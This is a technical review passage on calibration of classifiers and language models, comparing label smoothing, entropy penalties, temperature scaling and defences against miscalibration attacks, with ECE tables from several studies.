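Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. Three of them, adversarial training, DCA and SAM, change how the network is trained. DCA adds a penalty on the difference between confidence and accuracy to the loss, and SAM searches for weights around which the training loss is flat. The other defences in the table are applied to a network that is already trained. The table gives ECE on CIFAR-100 before and after the attack.

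| Defence | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 → 60.6 | 6.4 → 61.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.4 → 64.3 | 1.4 → 56.8 |
| DCA | 4.9 → 60.4 | 2.4 → 56.5 |
| SAM | 3.3 → 60.9 | 7.2 → 60.7 |
| Adversarial training | 3.5 → 43.1 | 6.6 → 51.9 |
| AAA, an adjustment of the outputs | 3.8 → 22.5 | 10.6 → 20.0 |
| Compression scaling | 5.1 → 21.8 | 4.4 → 13.7 |

Temperature scaling and the two training methods left the ECE after the attack about as high as it was with no defence. A low ECE on clean images was therefore almost no indication of the ECE under attack. Adversarial training helped more, but it reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 88.1% to 79.0%. Another version, trained on the confidence attacks, ended at 50.4 on the ResNet-50 and 53.7 on the transformer.

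Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, was the best or second-best defence by ECE on all three of their datasets with both networks. It raises low confidences into a narrow high range, on the assumption that an accurate network is usually right and that the attacker has done most damage by lowering confidence. This suits these networks, which were at least 88% accurate, but raising the low confidences of a network that is often wrong would itself cause overconfidence.

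Obadinma and colleagues did not test label smoothing, focal loss or an entropy penalty. Label smoothing might limit an overconfidence attack, since the gradient-based text attack left smoothed classifiers near their confidence ceiling but pushed most unsmoothed ones above 95% confidence. But underconfidence attacks did far more damage to the image networks Obadinma and colleagues tested, and label smoothing also lowers confidence in correct answers.

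## Experiments on text classifiers and language models

Text classifiers behave much like image classifiers. Label smoothing improves their raw calibration when new texts are far harder than the training texts, but standard training with temperature scaling does better when the shift is mild. The evidence for generative language models is more limited. Several studies find that label smoothing during fine-tuning lowers calibration error, but most leave out temperature scaling, and the two below that include it disagree.

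### BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar datasets

The clearest test of label smoothing on shifted text is Desai and Durrett's *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, from 2020. They fine-tuned two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which means that they continued training them on labelled data for a specific task. They then tested each model on held-out examples from the same dataset and on a related dataset that it had never seen:

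- In natural language inference (judging how one sentence relates to another), the model trained on SNLI and then met the broader MNLI, as in one of the attack experiments.
- In paraphrase detection, the model trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP) and then met pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- In commonsense reasoning, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. It trained on SWAG and then met HellaSWAG, a harder set whose examples exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models.

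Label smoothing moved 0.1 of the target probability to the wrong labels only, so the training loss was lowest at a confidence of 0.90. The table shows RoBERTa's ECE, averaged over five training runs. The accuracy column is for the model with standard training, and all temperatures were fitted on held-out in-distribution data.

| Test set | Accuracy | Standard | Standard, scaled | Smoothing | Smoothing, scaled |
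|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 91.2% | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 8.70 |
| MNLI | 78.8% | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| QQP (familiar) | 91.1% | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 8.69 |
| TwitterPPDB | 86.7% | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 5.31 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 82.5% | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 11.40 |
| HellaSWAG | 41.7% | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

On familiar data, label smoothing made calibration before temperature scaling two and a half to five times worse. On HellaSWAG, where accuracy fell by half, smoothing cut the ECE from 11.93 to 2.14, while temperature scaling barely helped the standard model. On MNLI, where accuracy fell by 12 points, the standard model with temperature scaling was the best calibrated. The results for BERT were similar, with smoothing giving a much lower ECE than the scaled standard model on HellaSWAG (5.73 against 12.83) and about the same ECE on MNLI (3.74 against 3.61).

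The subtraction that explained the ImageNet-v2 results also works for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG and MNLI. If the standard model was overconfident on SWAG and the smoothed one underconfident, smoothing lowered confidence relative to accuracy by 1.76 + 8.81, or about 10.6 points. Subtracting that from the 11.93 points of overconfidence on HellaSWAG leaves 1.4, and the measured ECE is 2.14. The same calculation predicts that the smoothed model is 4.7 points underconfident on MNLI, where the measured ECE is 4.50. It fails for the tweets, where it predicts about 1 point and the measured ECE is 8.91, probably because the smoothed model was overconfident on some tweets and underconfident on others.

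A large drop in accuracy is only a rough sign that smoothing will help, because a model can be inaccurate without being overconfident. Desai and Durrett split HellaSWAG's development set in half and took their main results from one half, where the standard BERT model had an accuracy of 34.5% and an ECE of 12.62. On the other half, its accuracy was 38.0% and its ECE was only 2.24. They give no figures for smoothing on this second half, but smoothing lowered BERT's confidence by about 12 points on SWAG, and a similar drop would have made it badly underconfident on the second half.

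Clean data gives little information about the temperature needed under a shift of this size. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG and 3.61 on HellaSWAG, so tuning on SWAG alone would have left the model's confidence almost unchanged. The difference between SNLI (1.20) and MNLI (1.41) was much smaller.

The last column of the table is hard to trust because fitting a temperature raised the smoothed RoBERTa's ECE by 2.3 to 2.6 points on all three familiar datasets. This should rarely happen on data of the same kind as the fitting data, since the search covered temperatures from 0.01 to 5 and a temperature of 1 changes nothing. Desai and Durrett do not explain the increase. The comparison between raw smoothing and scaled standard training does not depend on these figures.

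Pretraining also helped, as it did for shifted images. A small text model without pretraining had an ECE of 40.37 on HellaSWAG, more than three times RoBERTa's. On the tweets, however, a larger model without pretraining had a lower ECE than RoBERTa, 8.38 compared with 9.55.

### An entropy penalty hidden in a translation method

Translation is an extreme form of paraphrase because it changes nearly every word of a text but not the right answer. Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023) used it in *XFEVER* to test fact-checking models, which decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They machine-translated an English dataset into Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese. A multilingual BERT trained only on English had an ECE of 6.0 on the English test set and 14.6 on the Japanese one.

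They then trained on pairs made of an English text and its translation. The loss is the cross-entropy on both texts plus a term that grows as the two predictions drift apart. If $p$ is the prediction for the English text and $\tilde p$ the one for the translation, one version of this term is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p) + \text{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,p) = H(p,\tilde p) + H(\tilde p,p) - H(p) - H(\tilde p),$$

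where $H$ with two arguments is the cross-entropy between them. The last two terms are entropy penalties, one for each language. The table gives ECE for the multilingual BERT.

| Training | English | Japanese | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 6.0 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| Pairs, cross-entropy only | 8.7 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Pairs, with $\text{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\tilde p)$ only | 3.4 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
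| Pairs, with both directions | 1.5 | 5.3 | 3.1 |

The third row is the best evidence that the entropy terms contribute to the improvement in calibration. The single divergence contains an entropy penalty for the English prediction but none for the translation, and English calibration improved a great deal while Japanese calibration got slightly worse. Chang and colleagues also tried forcing the network's internal features to agree across languages, which involves no entropy term, and the average ECE stayed between 7.0 and 8.2.

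Every model that trained on pairs had seen all six languages, so these results do not cover an unfamiliar language. Mixing the translations into the training data without pairing them already lowered the average to 5.0. The experiments included no temperature-scaled baseline.

### Capital letters and a map fitted on clean text

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measures how well a post-training calibration correction, fitted on clean text, holds up on perturbed text. The perturbations are typing errors at two rates, all capitals, lower case without punctuation, cutting texts to their first half, and removing their tone. The paper does not compare training losses.

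The correction is a form of histogram binning. The table gives a macro-averaged ECE, in points, for text in capitals.

| Model | Clean text | Capitals | Capitals, corrected using clean text | Capitals, corrected using text in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 17.0 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuned version | 5.6 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 9.1 |

For the base version, the correction fitted on clean text gave 63% of the improvement that one fitted on capitals would have given, compared with 38% for the fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned version was three times better calibrated on clean text, but it lost most of that advantage on text in capitals.

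### Raising entropy on text that makes no sense

An entropy term can also act on damaged inputs instead of clean ones. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, started from the observation that question-answering models often answer confidently, and even correctly, when the text is too scrambled for a person to use. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by marking a span of words in a passage. They damaged the inputs by deleting all function words (such as "the" and "of"), deleting the question, shuffling the words within each sentence, or shuffling the order of the sentences.

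For an input $x$ with answer $y$ and a damaged copy $x_\sigma$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_\sigma)\bigr).$$

An ordinary entropy penalty uses the entropy of the prediction on $x$ itself, so it lowers confidence on texts that have a right answer. This method leaves the cross-entropy loss on clean text unchanged and trains the model to be less confident on text that is no longer answerable. It therefore resembles outlier exposure rather than training on corrupted texts that still have a right answer.

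As intended, training BERT with this method on text with its function words deleted raised the entropy of its predictions on such text from 3.4 to 11.9, the maximum for this task. Its accuracy on clean SQuAD questions stayed the same. But the increase in entropy often did not carry over to other kinds of damage. When BERT had trained only on deleted questions, its entropy on text without function words was 3.7, barely above the original 3.4. Training on all four kinds of damage at once solved this, except for BERT on changes to sentence order.

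Shinoda and colleagues had hoped that a model that can detect damaged text would also perform better on ordinary text. The table compares standard training with entropy maximisation on all four kinds of damage. Scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test set | BERT, standard | BERT, entropy | RoBERTa, standard | RoBERTa, entropy |
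|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (familiar) | 88.0 | 88.0 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| HotpotQA | 60.6 | 60.7 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| NewsQA | 55.8 | 55.3 | 64.3 | 63.6 |
| TriviaQA | 58.5 | 57.9 | 62.7 | 60.6 |
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 25.3 |
| SearchQA | 27.3 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 14.4 |
| SQuAD with a misleading sentence added | 50.8 | 50.7 | 62.6 | 61.9 |

No score improved by more than a point, and RoBERTa lost more than half its score on two datasets. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the damaged texts are too unnatural for a model to learn anything useful about real ones from them. Sentence shuffling seems to have caused most of the loss on Natural Questions, because RoBERTa's score fell to 17.5 when shuffling was the only damage used in training. People could still partly answer the questions after the sentences were shuffled, with an F1 of 53.2, so the model was being trained to be completely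 uncertain about passages that were often still readable.

The study measured answers and entropy but not calibration error, so it does not show whether confidence became more accurate on the new datasets. None of the models used an ordinary entropy penalty, so the study is not evidence against one either.

### What confidence means when a model writes its answer

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, while a generative language model builds its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary that can run to hundreds of thousands of entries. Measuring calibration requires a single confidence per answer, and there are several ways to get one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the model's probabilities, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing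 to answer.

The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $n$ tokens is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This formula gives long answers low values even when they are good. Four tokens at 90% each give 66%, and ten give 35%. Researchers often take the $n$-th root, which gives 90% in both cases, but the result is no longer the probability of any particular event.

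Another problem is that a model can split its probability between different wordings of the same answer. If it gives 50% to "Paris", 30% to "It is Paris" and 20% to "Lyon", its most likely string has a probability of 50%, but the two wordings that mean Paris have a combined probability of 80%. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies calibration over meanings in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration error was small in the settings where a fine-tuned copy of the model could easily learn to predict how the original would distribute its answers over meanings.

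In a language model, the three losses apply to next-token prediction. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, as in Gemma2-2B, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 sets a target of 0.90 for the correct token and about 0.0000004 for each of the others. Many tests use multiple-choice questions and rescale the probabilities of the options to sum to 1. With four options, a model that matched the smoothed target exactly would then give the correct one more than 99.999%, so the ceiling that smoothing puts on a classifier's confidence disappears. Smoothing can still lower confidence on such a test, because no model fits its targets exactly, but the algebra for classifiers does not predict by how much.

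The losses train stated confidence even less directly. If a model writes "I am 80% sure", label smoothing during training slightly lowers the probability of the token "80", but it does not push the number towards 60 when the model is right 60% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its statements are not, or the reverse, and that most users see only the statements.

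### Label smoothing during instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses, which teaches a model that only continues text to follow instructions. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that instruction tuning makes open models overconfident. They then tuned Mistral-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma2-2B on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at ε = 0.1. The table gives ECE, without and then with smoothing, on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (a wide range of academic subjects) and ARC-Easy (school science).

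| Instruction data | Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.9 → 7.1 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 7.0 → 3.7 |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 13.1 → 6.9 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Mistral-7B | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.8 → 3.0 |
| Tulu3Mixture | LLaMA3-8B | 5.0 → 1.2 | 5.8 → 3.5 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Gemma2-2B | 34.1 → 2.0 | 8.6 → 2.9 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 7.1 → 1.4 | 6.6 → 3.6 |
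| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 3.8 → 1.6 | 6.5 → 4.1 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 35.3 → 1.6 | 13.1 → 3.8 |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in every row and changed accuracy by at most about a point. The same held on HellaSWAG, but the published HellaSWAG figures with Alpaca are identical to the third decimal for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B, so one set is probably a copying error.

Huang and colleagues treat the test questions as out-of-distribution because they differ from the instruction data. In that limited sense, the improvement survived a shift. They did not test typing errors, paraphrases or attacks, and their table has no temperature-scaled baseline. Gemma2-2B was overconfident by about 34 points on MMLU regardless of its training data, and a single temperature usually corrects that kind of uniform error well.

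Smoothing helped less in smaller models. Among LLaMA3 models, the improvement was clear at 8 billion parameters and much weaker at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues argue that small models with large vocabularies can't become very confident. The size of a model's internal representation limits how far apart its logits can be, and a given gap produces less confidence when the vocabulary is larger. If one token's logit is 12 higher than every other, its probability is 84% with 32,000 tokens but only 39% with 256,000. Gemma2-2B doesn't fit this explanation, because it is small but extremely overconfident. Huang and colleagues attribute its overconfidence to its built-in soft cap on logits, which is puzzling, because a cap should limit confidence.

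Smoothing also adds more to memory use in a language model than in a classifier. Memory-saving versions of cross-entropy avoid storing the logits for the whole vocabulary at every position, but smoothing requires the sum of all of them. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma2-2B's vocabulary, a compiled version of the standard code used about 16,000 megabytes with smoothing and 8,000 without. Huang and colleagues wrote a routine that uses about 1,200 megabytes in either case.

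#### Languages outside the tuning data

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same recipe on other languages in a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. GlobalMMLU has four-option questions in 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX has questions with up to ten options in 29. The instruction data is mostly in widely used languages. The table gives ECE averaged over languages for the original model, the model tuned without smoothing, and the model tuned with smoothing at ε = 0.1.

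| Model and instruction data | GlobalMMLU | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 5.1 → 31.7 → 4.4 | 4.0 → 17.1 → 8.7 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3Mixture | 5.1 → 18.5 → 4.3 | 4.0 → 10.0 → 5.9 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 4.1 → 5.3 → 4.3 | 15.0 → 13.2 → 11.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3Mixture | 4.1 → 6.6 → 4.6 | 15.0 → 12.9 → 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 2.3 → 7.1 → 3.2 | 14.3 → 15.9 → 15.3 |
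| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu3Mixture | 2.3 → 7.3 → 3.8 | 14.3 → 16.3 → 14.8 |

On GlobalMMLU, label smoothing removed most of the damage that tuning did to calibration. In Yoruba, for example, which the tuning data does not contain, tuning raised the models' confidence without raising their accuracy. Label smoothing on the training data in other languages limited that rise.

On the harder MMLU-ProX, smoothing made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B, whose calibration error stayed at about 15 points. On the same benchmark, tuning without smoothing did not harm Mistral-7B's calibration. An unfamiliar language is a natural and realistic shift, but it is the only one in the study, and there is again no temperature-scaled baseline.

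### Penalising only what the model already knows

Fine-tuning data often repeats what a language model learned in pretraining, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, showed that this overlap causes much of the overconfidence. They sorted training questions by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them and fine-tuned it on different mixtures. When trained on questions it could already answer, the model stopped improving in test accuracy after about 200 steps, while its confidence kept rising. With new material, accuracy and confidence rose together. Deleting the known questions improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another.

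Their method, CogCalib, adds a calibration term only to examples that the model already fits well:

$$L = -\log p_y + \alpha\, L_{\text{cal}} \quad \text{if } -\log p_y \le t, \qquad L = -\log p_y \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

The term $L_{\text{cal}}$ can be label smoothing, its margin version, or an entropy penalty, and the method updates the threshold $t$ during training. Focal loss also treats well-fitted examples differently, but by shrinking their cross-entropy. The method takes the opposite approach to Han and colleagues, who want a network to be unsure about hard examples. Applying the calibration term to all examples, or to a random selection, lowered accuracy.

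They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives ECE on OpenBookQA and six other tests. They set the temperature using OpenBookQA.

| Test set | Standard | Scaled | Ensemble of three | Selective smoothing | Selective entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
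| ARC-Challenge | 18.0 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.5 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| MMLU, business | 18.4 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| MMLU, culture | 17.6 | 16.7 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| MMLU, history | 19.2 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 6.3 |
| MMLU, psychology | 23.4 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

Both losses beat temperature scaling on every test, which is unexpected given the image studies. Accuracy stayed close to that of standard training. The other models, with up to 13 billion parameters, generally showed the same advantage over temperature scaling.

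A constant drop in confidence explains most of the label-smoothing results. Smoothing reduced ECE on OpenBookQA by 8.7 points. Subtracting 8.7 from the standard model's ECE on the six other tests gives 9.3, 4.8, 9.7, 8.9, 10.5 and 14.7, all within 2.4 points of the smoothed model's measured values. The entropy-penalised model had a higher ECE on OpenBookQA than on five of the six other tests. This would happen if the penalty left the model underconfident on familiar questions and the shift then closed the gap between its accuracy and its confidence.

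If a constant drop explains the gain, a suitable temperature should have achieved something similar. The temperature-scaled baseline here looks too weak, since it removed only 1.3 of the 11.2 points of ECE on OpenBookQA itself, whereas scaling removed 55% to 66% of the ECE of BERT and RoBERTa on familiar data. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write free-text answers and fitted the temperature on the $n$-th root of each answer's probability. Applying that temperature to OpenBookQA's multiple-choice questions raised the ECE from 12.7 to 40.7, so a temperature that suits one definition of confidence can work very badly for another.

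### After training on human preferences

Chat models are usually trained further on people's judgements of which responses are better, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that untuned models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that both instruction tuning and RLHF worsen calibration even when they raise accuracy. One reason they give is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing. All four open models in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) had gone through RLHF or DPO and had notably poor calibration.

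*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned several aligned models again on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical test. Label smoothing did little to improve the calibration of two of them. The table gives the ECE of these two models on the same kinds of questions and on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Correction | Familiar questions | ARC-Challenge |
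|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu, after DPO | None | 19.5 | 12.1 |
| | Temperature scaling | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| | Label smoothing | 19.0 | 10.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, after RLHF | None | 14.2 | 8.5 |
| | Temperature scaling | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| | Label smoothing | 12.2 | 8.2 |

Temperature scaling did better in all four comparisons, as it usually does on images. The new questions were easier than the familiar ones (the Llama model's accuracy was 78% against 62%), so they test calibration on different data but not on harder data. The study's own method, a fine-tuning loss that targets calibration directly, cut the Llama model's ECE to 2.4 on familiar questions but did no better than temperature scaling on ARC-Challenge (6.9).

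The timing of smoothing may explain part of the conflict with CogCalib, which applied it during the fine-tuning that would otherwise have caused the overconfidence. Here it was applied afterwards, in a short extra round of training on an already overconfident model. The strength of the temperature-scaled baseline probably matters at least as much, since scaling removed 42% and 58% of the ECE on familiar questions here and 12% in the CogCalib experiment.

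There is little public calibration data to compare for the most capable models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. The language models trained with these losses in the studies above are all open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.
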